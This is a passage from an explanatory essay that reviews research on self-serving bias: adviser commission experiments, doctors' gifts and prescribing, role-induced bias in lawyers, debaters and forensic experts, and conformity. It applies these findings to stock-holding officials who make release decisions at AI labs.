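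If the bias came only from advisers who read the ball correctly and then chose the money, it would not matter whether they learned about the commission before or after seeing the ball. The difference of 17 percentage points therefore suggests that people who already know about the commission read the evidence differently. Guilt could also explain the difference, because an adviser who has already concluded that A is better might feel guiltier about recommending B. The advisers' estimates of B's quality count against this explanation, because they moved with the recommendations even though the researchers paid for accurate estimates. But advisers gave these estimates after recommending a gamble, so some may have adjusted them to fit.

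Seeing the evidence first removed only part of the bias. Advisers whose commission agreed with the evidence still recommended the wrong gamble 11% to 14% of the time. If advisers with no commission would have made about as many mistakes, a commission that conflicted with the evidence raised the rate of bad advice by roughly 68 percentage points when advisers learned of it before seeing the evidence, and 48 when they learned of it afterward. Seeing the evidence first would then have removed a little under a third of the effect. The rest could be conscious selfishness or bias that set in later.

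Showing the evidence alongside the commission was not enough either. In a further test, advisers who saw both on one screen behaved like those who had seen the commission first. The auditors' results fit this. Moore and colleagues had asked half of the auditors to work out their own figures before judging the company's, but this made no difference, perhaps because the auditors already knew who had hired them.

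### A model of convenient forgetting

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain the order effect with a model adapted from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. A person first meets the evidence and later makes the decision, working from what he remembers. Let $\phi$ be the chance that the evidence is unwelcome, $\lambda$ the chance that he takes it in, and $p$ the chance that he pushes it aside if he takes it in and finds it unwelcome. If he later remembers no evidence, the probability that it was in fact unwelcome is

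$$r = \frac{\lambda p \phi + (1-\lambda)\phi}{\lambda p \phi + (1-\lambda)}$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 1 (both invented values), so that he always pushes unwelcome evidence aside. If he is attentive and $\lambda$ is 0.9, then $r$ is about 0.91. He knows he rarely misses anything, so a blank memory should make him suspicious. If he is distracted and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then $r$ is about 0.67, and he can more easily attribute the blank to ordinary inattention. Distraction therefore makes it easier for him to forget unwelcome evidence without suspecting himself. In the model, $\lambda$ is lower when he sees the commission first, because the commission draws his attention away from the ball.

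Advisers who had chosen to see the commission first held beliefs that suggested they had paid less attention to the ball, but there was only weak evidence that they then used their inattention to suppress more of the unwelcome clues.

### People who choose to be blind

A larger experiment tested whether advisers expected the commission to affect them by asking which they preferred to see first, the commission or the evidence. When the choice was free, 55% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law asked to see the evidence first, as did 45% of a general online sample. Among people in the general sample who had to give up a third of their commission to get the order they wanted, 30% paid to see the evidence first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Some of those who wanted the evidence first said they did not want the incentive "clouding their judgment".

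So some people do foresee the bias, and some appear to arrange for it, which complicates the picture of honest people who notice nothing. But good intentions alone gave little protection. The researchers sometimes overrode an adviser's choice of order. When advisers got the order they had asked for and faced a conflict, those who wanted to see the commission first recommended the gamble that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who wanted to see the evidence first. When both groups got the opposite order, the gap disappeared, and advisers who had wanted the evidence first gave advice about as self-serving as that of advisers who had wanted the commission first.

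An official who owns stock in his lab always knows about his stake before he reads the test results. He is in the same position as the advisers who saw the commission first, even if he would have preferred to read the results first.

### When the payment stops

A payment can keep distorting an adviser's judgment after it is taken away. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a bonus for recommending the riskiest of three gambles, which was designed so that it should appeal only to people who like risk. The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus either time. In these later choices, those who had been offered the bonus picked the riskiest gamble up to six times as often as those who had not.

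In a summary for LSE's business blog, the two economists report that more than half the advisers recommended the risky gamble when they were paid to, and almost none did when they weren't. When choosing for themselves, slightly under 10% of the advisers who had never been offered a bonus took the gamble, compared with almost three times that share of those who had. Advisers who had been offered a bonus also recommended the gamble to 30% of their second clients, while the other advisers almost never did.

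The advisers' choices for themselves are the most revealing, since a person who privately thinks a gamble is bad has a good reason not to take it. Chen and Gesche's explanation is that advisers who changed their advice as soon as the bonus ended would be admitting they had been bought, so those who dislike that thought persuade themselves that the gamble was good all along. Advisers may instead have just wanted to look consistent, or the bonus may have made them think harder about the risky gamble's attractions.

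Ending the bonus did reduce the share of advisers recommending the risky gamble, from more than half to 30%. The experiment covered only a single small bonus and a few decisions. Chen and Gesche think advisers who have earned commissions for many years might take considerable time to recover, which is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, an official who sells his stock shortly before a decision could still be defending conclusions he reached while he owned it.

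### How far the results reach

Moore and colleagues recruited the participants for their company valuations through local newspapers and on university campuses, and their average age was 24 in one experiment and 22 in the other. The auditors were professionals but still showed bias, and their years of experience made no difference to their answers. They were also unusually wary, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Carnegie Mellon University also reports that financial planners showed motivated bias in a study of how people judge conflict-of-interest policies.

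The clarity of the evidence probably matters more than who is judging it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite many studies in which people act more selfishly when ambiguity gives them an excuse. The advisers in their own experiment had only one ball to go on, and the auditors' cases had no settled answer. Both experiments may therefore overstate how much a stake affects judgments based on strong evidence. A lab official could explain away a low score on a test that might have missed something much more easily than a model that had plainly carried out an attack.

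Some related findings have failed to replicate. A well-known 2015 experiment reported that people come to believe others are selfish when that belief gives them an excuse to be selfish too. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated it with some changes and a larger sample and did not find the effect. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. Verrina also considered two other replication attempts and concludes that self-serving beliefs about other people in strategic situations are sensitive to the details and hard to capture. When Batmanov and Grigoryeva re-analysed another experiment on motivated beliefs and excluded participants who had made basic errors in updating their beliefs, several of its main results lost statistical significance.

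Neither failure bears directly on the advisers or the company valuers, who were judging evidence in front of them, but both are a reason not to treat every report of self-serving belief as settled. The order effect has more support than most such findings, but Saccardo and Serra-Garcia worked on both papers that report it, so a replication by an unconnected team would add further support. The wider theory is also unfinished. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) examines three open questions about it.

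### Fortunes and pledges

The commissions in these experiments were tiny compared with a stake in a frontier lab. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold, taking the commission from 15 cents to as much as $15, and found no significant change in the effect of order. That is mildly reassuring about the small sums, but only 110 people took part at the highest level, and $15 is still a small amount.

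A very large stake could bias judgment more, because it gives people more reason to want a particular answer. It could also bias judgment less, if the conflict is so obvious that people take precautions or fear for their reputation should they turn out to be wrong. Moore and colleagues doubt that such fears cancel the bias, because the rewards for pleasing a client are immediate and certain while the penalties are distant and unlikely. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's model suggests that with enough money on offer, people may stop feeling torn and take it knowingly instead of deceiving themselves. Consistent with this, far fewer advisers (13%) paid to see the commission first when it was only one cent, but doubling it from 15 to 30 cents did not similarly raise demand. None of these experiments offered anyone a life-changing sum, so they can't show which of these effects would be strongest.

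The experiments also do not show what happens when people have promised their gains to charity, because the advisers and agents in them kept what they earned. A pledge removes some of the selfish motive, which might reduce the bias. But it also gives holders a respectable reason to want the stock to rise, and they may be less wary of a motive they are proud of. Bias can occur even without personal gain, since the agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low valuation of E-Settle and still came to believe the one that suited their client.

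## What doctors said about industry gifts and what their prescriptions showed

Researchers can compare what doctors say about drug companies' gifts with what they prescribe. This is a harder test of self-assurance than any experiment with 15-cent commissions, because the decisions are real and doctors have long training and a duty to their patients.

### What doctors said

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 of the 117 first- and second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) in a university's internal medicine programme. While 61% said that industry promotions did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought other physicians were also unaffected. Thirteen residents considered conference lunches inappropriate and 18 considered pens inappropriate, but all of them had accepted the gift they objected to.

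A 2010 survey in the *Archives of Surgery* found a smaller gap. Among more than 500 physicians and students at hospitals affiliated with the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, about 36% thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing and 52% thought they affected their colleagues'. The lead author, Deborah Korenstein, said in ACP Internist's *Guidelines getting tougher on industry, but physicians are not* (2010) that people were probably underestimating the influence on themselves, not overestimating it in others. The public seems to agree with her. *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* reported that 56.2% of 1,000 members of the public thought restaurant meals influenced prescribing, compared with 10.5% of 1,636 physicians.

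But everyone in these surveys may have been right. If 39% of the residents were influenced and the rest were not, then the 61% were right about themselves, and the majority were right that other physicians are not immune. To find out who was wrong, we have to look at the prescriptions.

### What the prescriptions showed

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, studied the use of two drugs before and after drug companies invited doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to symposia at holiday resorts. Both drugs were intravenous and given only to hospital patients, so pharmacy stock records could be used to track them. The researchers interviewed ten invited doctors for each symposium, and most of those who attended believed such a trip would not change their prescribing. Between the 22 months before each symposium and the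 17 months after, average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Large hospitals and major medical centres elsewhere in the country showed a significantly different pattern over the same period.

These increases are large, but the study has limitations. Stock records cover everyone who used the drug, so they cannot show whether the doctors who denied being influenced were the ones who changed their prescribing. The doctors were also predicting their own behaviour, which differs from explaining a choice they had already made. The trip to the resort also included a symposium, so the talks may have persuaded them.

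Most gifts are much smaller than a holiday. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared how often American doctors who had accepted meals from drug companies, and those who had not, chose the promoted brand over other drugs of its type. MDedge's *One meal increases odds of doctors prescribing drugs* reports a sample of 279,669 physicians and a typical single meal worth under $20. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*, doctors who had accepted one meal had 1.18 times the odds of choosing the brand for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 and 1.70 times for two blood-pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

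An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If doctors who received no meal chose desvenlafaxine for 5% of the relevant patients (an invented figure), a ratio of 2.18 would mean that doctors who received a meal chose it for about 10%. For rosuvastatin, a starting share of 10% would correspond to 11.6% among doctors who received a meal. Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed more of the promoted drugs. DeJong and colleagues reported all of these findings as associations and did not claim that the meals caused them.

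Many other researchers have found the same association. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. Payments were associated with more prescribing in 89 of the analyses, and no study had only null results. In 25 studies, larger or more frequent payments were associated with larger differences in prescribing, and in nine, the timing was also consistent with payments affecting prescribing. However, 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias, and studies that found no association may have gone unpublished.

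The pattern has at least one exception. Another review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, found no significant link between attending industry-paid lunches and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug.

Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003) argue in *All Gifts Large and Small* that gifts work by creating a sense of obligation, and that even a trivial gift can do this. They cite a pharmacy whose customers spent 17% more after receiving a 50-cent key chain, and a veterans' charity that got replies from 35% of recipients when its appeals included a small gift and 18% when they did not. They also say that the feeling of obligation does not depend on the size of the gift, but the results on more expensive meals suggest that this goes too far. A meal also gives a sales representative time with the doctor, though, and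 the sales talk may matter more than the food.

### Whether companies pick doctors who already like the drug

Sales representatives choose which doctors to take to lunch. If they prefer doctors who already prescribe their drug heavily, those doctors will have both more lunches and more prescriptions, even if the lunches change nothing. A dose-response pattern doesn't rule this out, since a company may well spend the most on its best customers. A change in prescribing after a lunch doesn't prove that the lunch caused it either. Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* points out that doctors who attend sales pitches may already want to change what they prescribe. The same article objects that researchers have mostly studied promotion in circumstances where it could only do harm.

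The criticism about selection is fair for much of the literature. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) reports that more than half of the 36 studies in the 2021 review did not account for companies' targeting of high prescribers. Agreement among such studies is less reassuring than it looks, because they could all contain the same error.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 physicians matched on their recorded characteristics. Those who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 had 57.8 more claims for it in 2017 than those who did not. But that gap grew by only 2.4 claims from 2016 to 2017, so nearly all of it already existed in 2016. Earlier payments, or payments made during 2016, could have caused some of the existing gap, so 2.4 is probably too low an estimate of the payments' effect, but 57.8 is probably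 far too high.

### Comparing doctors with themselves

One way round the problem is to compare the same doctor at times with and without a recent payment. Anything constant about that doctor, such as a lasting fondness for expensive drugs, then drops out. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, made both kinds of comparison for cancer patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They chose treatments that guidelines advise against or that cost more without working better:

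- denosumab, a bone drug, for a type of prostate cancer in which guidelines do not recommend it
- growth factors that prevent infection, for patients whose chemotherapy carries a low risk of it
- nab-paclitaxel, a dearer version of an older drug that works as well
- branded drugs for which an equivalent cheaper version existed

The table gives the difference in use, in percentage points, between patients whose doctor had received a payment from the maker in the past year and patients whose doctor had not.

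| Treatment | Comparing different doctors | Comparing each doctor with themselves (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Growth factors | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Branded drugs | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

The stricter comparison removes more than half of the denosumab gap and almost all of the growth factor gap. Selection therefore explains most of the difference in the simple comparisons, but not all of it. The payments were also small, with a median yearly total of $63 for denosumab among doctors who received any.

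The stricter comparison can miss real effects. If years of lunches have led a doctor to prescribe nab-paclitaxel regularly, and the doctor prescribes it just as often in a year without lunches, the comparison will show no effect from the lunches.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that payments made the most difference where the guidance was least clear. A prominent list of things cancer doctors should avoid included the unnecessary growth factors. The main guideline on denosumab advised against it only indirectly, by describing it as similar to another drug and advising against that drug. Four treatments are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the laboratory findings about ambiguous evidence.

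Carey, Daly and Li followed more than 20,000 doctors and 99 cancer drugs month by month from 2014 to 2018, and found that spending on a drug rose by 4% after its maker paid the doctor. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Of these payments, 97% were for meals and 90% were below $35. An earlier study by Carey, Lieber and Miller found effects of a similar size for drugs that patients take at home.

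This abrupt timing is hard to explain if companies simply target doctors who already favor their drugs. But a doctor might agree to a meeting because she has just become interested in the drug, and that interest would explain both the lunch and the prescriptions. To rule this out, researchers need a case where some doctors get fewer lunches for reasons unrelated to the doctors themselves.

### Doctors who happened to work near a strict hospital

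In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) estimated how meals from sales representatives affected cardiologists' prescribing of two heavily promoted statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), Lipitor and Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. They used a spillover from the conflict-of-interest rules of American teaching hospitals. When a hospital restricts meals for its own doctors, sales representatives have less to gain from visiting the area, so nearby doctors not bound by the rules get fewer meals too.

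Grennan and colleagues estimated that a relationship with the company that included at least one meal raised the average cardiologist's prescribing of the promoted statin by 34%, about as much as a $28 cut in what the patient had to pay. This is far above the 4% for cancer drugs, but the studies covered different drugs, and Carey and colleagues measured what follows one payment rather than the effect of having a relationship with the company at all.

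The method assumes that strict and lenient hospitals do not differ in other ways that affect prescribing nearby. Grennan and colleagues checked this against many characteristics of doctors, patients and markets, and the result held up, although they found it important to compare doctors in similar markets. The spillover was also weaker farther from the hospital, as expected if sales visits caused it.

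They also found that companies targeted cardiologists who would otherwise have prescribed *less* of their drug than average, if those doctors had many patients and were likely to respond. The usual selection objection, that companies target doctors who would prescribe more of their drug anyway, is therefore wrong about the direction of selection in this market.

Some doctors hardly respond at all. The effect was about twice the average for cardiologists at the 90th percentile of responsiveness, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero for those at the 10th percentile. So some of the residents who said promotions did not influence them were probably right.

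### Whether patients were worse off

A change in prescribing isn't necessarily for the worse. Doctors often defend meetings with sales representatives as a way to learn about new drugs. If a doctor learns something true and useful from a representative, she may be right when she later says that the evidence persuaded her rather than the lunch, and her patients may benefit.

The best evidence that payments can benefit patients comes from the statin study. Doctors prescribe statins to fewer patients than guidelines recommend, and following the American College of Cardiology's 2013 guidelines in full would have raised their use by 24%. A nudge towards statins could therefore help patients even if its purpose was to sell an expensive brand. Grennan and colleagues modelled a ban on payments. In their model, payments harmed patients and insurers if doctors' choices without payments already reflected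 patients' interests, because the branded pills cost around seven times as much as generic ones. But using clinical data on how much statins prolong life, they concluded that doctors under-prescribed enough for payments to benefit patients on balance.

This conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to the extra years of life in the model, and it applies to a class of drugs that many untreated people should have been taking. Grennan and colleagues expect the balance to vary widely across other drugs.

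The cancer studies are less favourable to the industry. If sales visits mainly informed doctors, paid doctors should have used fewer discouraged treatments, but they used more denosumab, which can cause dangerously low calcium and damage to the jawbone. Carey, Daly and Li found no improvement in survival among patients of doctors who received payments. Their data rule out a drop in one-year mortality larger than about 0.74 percentage points, or 4.2% of the average rate. These doctors had also begun treating patients with a lower risk of dying, which by itself should have lowered mortality. The researchers acknowledge that a benefit to those healthier patients might take more than two years to appear.

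Carey, Lieber and Miller found no improvement in the quality of prescribing and no clear evidence of harm to patients (Medical Xpress, *After free lunch*, 2020). They concluded only that the payments "do not seem to be obviously helpful".

So contact with industry has probably helped some patients and wasted money on others. Neither result supports doctors' claims that gifts don't influence them, because a dinner that leads a cardiologist to prescribe more statins has influenced her even if the statins save lives.

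### Whether the denials came from the right doctors

All these studies measure averages, so they cannot show whether the doctors who denied being influenced were the ones who resisted. *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry, Their Perceptions, and the Effects* (Lieb and Scheurich, 2014) came closer to answering this by matching the answers of 160 German doctors with a year of each doctor's prescribing data. Of those who answered the question about influence, 66 said sales representatives influenced them occasionally or frequently, and 91 said rarely or never.

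The two groups prescribed similarly. Doctors who admitted being influenced prescribed an average of €219 per patient in branded drugs still under patent, and those who largely denied it prescribed €226. The first group prescribed somewhat larger quantities of these drugs, but the difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold the researchers had set to account for their many comparisons.

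The 62 doctors who never attended industry-sponsored courses devoted 83% of their spending to generics where a generic existed, compared with 76% for those who attended at least rarely. Asking doctors about their course attendance would have been a better way to guess which ones favoured expensive brands than asking about their susceptibility. Observers in Pronin and Kugler's experiments had the same advantage when they judged test-takers by their behaviour.

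The study is small, and only 11.5% of the doctors contacted took part. It also measured how much doctors prescribed, not how far sales visits had changed their prescribing, so a doctor who correctly reported being swayed could still prescribe fewer brand-name drugs than a colleague who had always preferred them. The study is weak evidence that doctors' denials of influence are uninformative, but more direct evidence than the large studies of payments.

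Doctors' confidence that gifts don't influence them could even be a sign of bias. Katz and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which doctors who had received more gifts were more likely to believe that gifts did not influence them. Receiving gifts may encourage this belief, or doctors who hold it may see no reason to refuse gifts. Either way, if the doctors who receive the most gifts are also the most influenced, biased doctors will deny influence more often than unbiased ones. The likelihood ratio for a denial would then fall below 1, and hearing "it doesn't affect me" should make a listener slightly more suspicious.

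### A justification that works on people who reject it

In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein tested a common justification for accepting gifts, that doctors have earned a few perks through years of hard work and poor pay. They recruited 301 American residents in paediatrics and family medicine for what looked like a survey about values and quality of life.

The researchers randomly assigned the residents to three groups, and all three rated how acceptable various gifts and other dealings with industry were. The control group of 60 gave only these ratings. A second group of 120 first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, such as lost sleep, low salaries and debt. Before rating the gifts, the remaining 121 answered the same questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justified taking gifts.

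On a five-point scale, the average acceptability of gifts was 2.86 in the control group, 3.13 after the reminders of sacrifice, and 3.44 after the suggested justification. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bad Medicine* reports the same result as the share of residents willing to accept gifts, which rose from 21.7% to 47.5% and then to 60.3%. The effect looks larger in percentages than in averages because a modest shift in ratings can move many people past the cutoff for being counted as willing.

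Most residents rejected the justification when asked about it directly, and the shift in ratings came from them. Residents who accepted it found gifts fairly acceptable in all three groups, so the questions had little room to change their ratings. Sorting residents by their answer is slightly risky because the experiment affected how many accepted the justification (47% in the group that saw it early, about 31% in the others). But that effect should have removed the most easily persuaded residents from those who rejected it, which makes the shift among the rest more striking.

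The residents' sense of hardship was also easy to manipulate. Some reported their salary on a scale whose lowest option went up to $100,000 and whose highest started at $350,000, which made nearly every resident's pay look low. Half of the residents given scales like this rated their working conditions "okay" or worse, compared with 37% of those given scales that made their pay and sleep look generous.

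Sah and Loewenstein measured what residents said about gifts, not what they accepted or prescribed. Their experiment suggests that a resident could truthfully say she doesn't think hardship justifies gifts, and still feel easier about them because someone had just reminded her of her own hardship. People at AI labs could tell themselves similar things, for example that they work punishing hours or gave up a quieter career to make the technology safer. Nobody has tested whether such thoughts make them more comfortable with their stock, but an official who sincerely rejected the excuse could not settle the question by saying so.

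### Thousands of prescriptions and one release

Trained people with a duty to others can sincerely deny an influence that has changed their decisions, and this applies to AI labs as well as to medicine. The medical figures, however, do not transfer to AI labs. A lunch comes from an outsider who wants something in return, while stock creates no obligation to anyone. Stock can also be worth thousands of times as much as a lunch, and there is no reason to expect its effect to fade after a few months while the official still holds it.

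Researchers could discover this about doctors because prescribing produces many comparable records. A cardiologist makes similar choices for hundreds of patients, as do thousands of other cardiologists, some of whom receive no payments. An AI lab's release decision is a single judgment about a model unlike the last one, and most of the people making it hold stock in the lab.

A rough calculation gives the scale of the difficulty. Suppose that a financial stake made officials 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve a model, the same as the denosumab effect, and that they approved about half of the models they considered. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

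$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.074^2} \approx 716$$

independent decisions by people with a stake, and as many by people without one. A lab that made ten such decisions a year would need more than 140 years to make them all.

Outcomes would not help much either. Carey and colleagues could count deaths among thousands of patients, but a lab that releases a dangerous model may see no harm for months or, with luck, none at all. So unlike the doctors, an official who says his stock has never affected a release decision faces no record that could contradict him.

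Smaller judgments, such as how much weight a caveat deserves, are easier to study because staff make many of them before each release. If a lab recorded these judgments and had people without stock in the company make some of them independently, using the same files, it could begin to see whether the two groups tend to judge differently.

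## How assigned sides, colleagues and employers change judgment

People with no stock in a lab could still judge its models too kindly, much as the E-Settle agents on a flat fee came to favour their clients. People can come to believe a conclusion because they argue for it or because they work with colleagues who believe it. A company's judgment can also be biased by who joins and who leaves, even if nobody there changes their mind.

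### Reading the same file from two sides

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues based several experiments on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair of participants, one played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of case material and knew that the other had too. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and a close guess earned a reward. The two then tried to agree on a settlement.

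The 1995 version, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, changed only the order of events. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, while others learned them just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their guesses. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compiles figures showing that reading the file in role widened the gap between the motorcyclist's guess and the driver's by $25,491, a large amount in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information.

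The true effect is probably smaller. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference. The effect on guesses about the judge was also smaller, at 0.39 standard deviations compared with 0.93 in the original.

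These participants gained or lost a few dollars depending on the settlement, but the law students in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) had no money at stake. In groups of three, 391 students held a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading, with one arguing for the government, one for the trader, and one sitting as the judge. Spamann then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win in the real court. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. The student judges fell in between. The students had not chosen their sides, so the two groups should have made similar predictions. The gap reveals bias whichever side was right, because at least one group was wrong on average.

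Most of these students had at most half an hour with the materials before a ten-minute argument. Students in one semester received their roles five days ahead, and the gap was, if anything, smaller. That semester differed in other ways too, but its results don't support the idea that people grow more biased the longer they represent a side.

Reminding people to be neutral had no detectable effect in Spamann's study. Just before some students made their prediction, he told them that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". He tried this in only two of the six semesters and could have missed a small effect. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier told disputants about the bias, but this changed neither the bias nor the rate of settlement (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). The disputants expected the other side to be biased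 and seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

Making people write down the weaknesses of their own case did help. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues with 49 pairs of business students, the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by an average of $21,783 in ordinary pairs and $4,676 in pairs who had listed their weaknesses. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 35% in the first group and 4% in the second. The instructions also mentioned that judges often award plaintiffs less than they expect and make defendants pay more than they expect, so some students may have followed that hint. Even so, a lab would probably get better judgment from an official by asking him to write out the case against a release than by reminding him to be objective.

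### Debaters who persuade themselves

Competitive debaters, unlike students playing at litigation, are practised at arguing a side they did not choose. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, assigned each team a side at random, and gave everyone 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches began, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, including one about the share of British people who thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The researchers offered prizes for accuracy, so debaters had a reason to say what they believed.

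After just 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already rated a statement about 7 percentage points more likely to be true if it favored their side. They also became more confident in the strength of their side's case. When they were asked whether teams arguing their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference, the two sides' answers differed by about 6 points. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate.

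After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more opposing arguments, but the two sides' factual beliefs still differed by about 5 points and their confidence by about 8. Most of the difference in factual beliefs remained at the end of the tournament. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but just as much in their confidence.

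Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how people prepare. A debater spends most of his 15 minutes on arguments for his own side, ends up knowing more of them, and fails to allow for having looked harder there. This can happen even if he doesn't want a particular answer. Being convinced may also help debaters perform better, since those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores.

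The effect is modest. A 7-point gap means each side moved about 3.5 points from where a neutral person would be, and the average effect across the three measures was about 21% of what comparable laboratory studies had found. It also varied widely between motions. The large figures from the motorcycle case are therefore a poor guide to how far arguing for something shifts an experienced person's judgment. A shift of a few points could still matter to a lab if a risk is close to the line between two ratings.

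People on the debating circuit know about this bias. The tournament judges predicted its effect on confidence almost exactly (7.7 points against an actual 7.2) and somewhat overestimated its effect on factual beliefs. As with the disputants, the bias occurred even though people knew about it in general.

Someone drafting a risk report is in a similar position to a debater. Other colleagues look for gaps in Anthropic's drafts, and the experiments suggest that their judgment would depend on which side they think they are on. If they really see themselves as opponents, they should come to find the gaps more serious than a neutral reader would, which would partly offset the drafters' bias.

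### Experts and the side that hired them

Expert witnesses, unlike debaters, are supposed to give the same opinion whichever side calls them. It is hard to tell from real trials whether they do, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case. If prosecution experts judge an offender to be more dangerous than defence experts do, the lawyers may have picked experts who already leaned that way.

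In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders' case files on two standard risk assessment instruments. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

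If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.85}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no bias it would be 0.50. This was the largest of the effects, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that *some* experts lean towards the side that retains them, a tendency known as adversarial allegiance. Some experts may also have hoped for more work from the side they thought they were serving, so the experiment does not completely separate loyalty from money.

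Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see themselves as biased. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto described his profession's attitude to the magazine as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". The experts had some excuse, because comparing the two groups reveals the bias, but an expert cannot tell from his own high score whether it reflects allegiance or a strict but even-handed reading of the file.

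In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed forensic examiners and found that they were more likely to see bias as a problem in their field than in their own judgments, though any one of them might be right about their own.

Lawyers' forecasts of their real cases also tend to be too hopeful. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys to name a minimum goal for a case heading for trial and to estimate their chance of reaching it. Overall, the attorneys were overconfident. But attorneys have some choice about whom they represent, so they may have been hopeful about a case before taking it. AI researchers choose their employers too, so it is just as hard to say how much working at a lab has changed their views.

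### Conformity that people see only in others

An official at a lab may end up agreeing with his colleagues even though nobody assigned him to. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, asked 44 Princeton students to vote on 18 proposals about university policy. Each proposal came with a note on whether a panel of Princeton undergraduates supported it. The researchers had made up the panel's positions at random, so students who ignored the panel would have agreed with it on nine proposals on average. The actual average was 10.55, about what one would expect if the students had followed the panel on three proposals and ignored it on the other 15.

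The students then looked at their own votes and at a record that supposedly belonged to another participant, which agreed with the panel exactly as often. They rated the panel's influence at 3.07 out of 7 on themselves and 3.61 on the other student. They also remembered agreeing with the panel less often than the other student had. A low rating was reasonable, since following the panel on three proposals out of 18 is not much, but they had no grounds for rating the other student higher when both records agreed with the panel equally often.

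Even after reading a person's thoughts, observers saw more party influence on that person than the person reported. In the experiment with Californian ballot initiatives, students voted with their party on an average of 2.38 of three initiatives, against 1.5 expected by chance. They rated how much their party had influenced them at 3.97 out of 7. Other students, who read the voters' written thoughts as well as their votes, rated that influence at 4.84.

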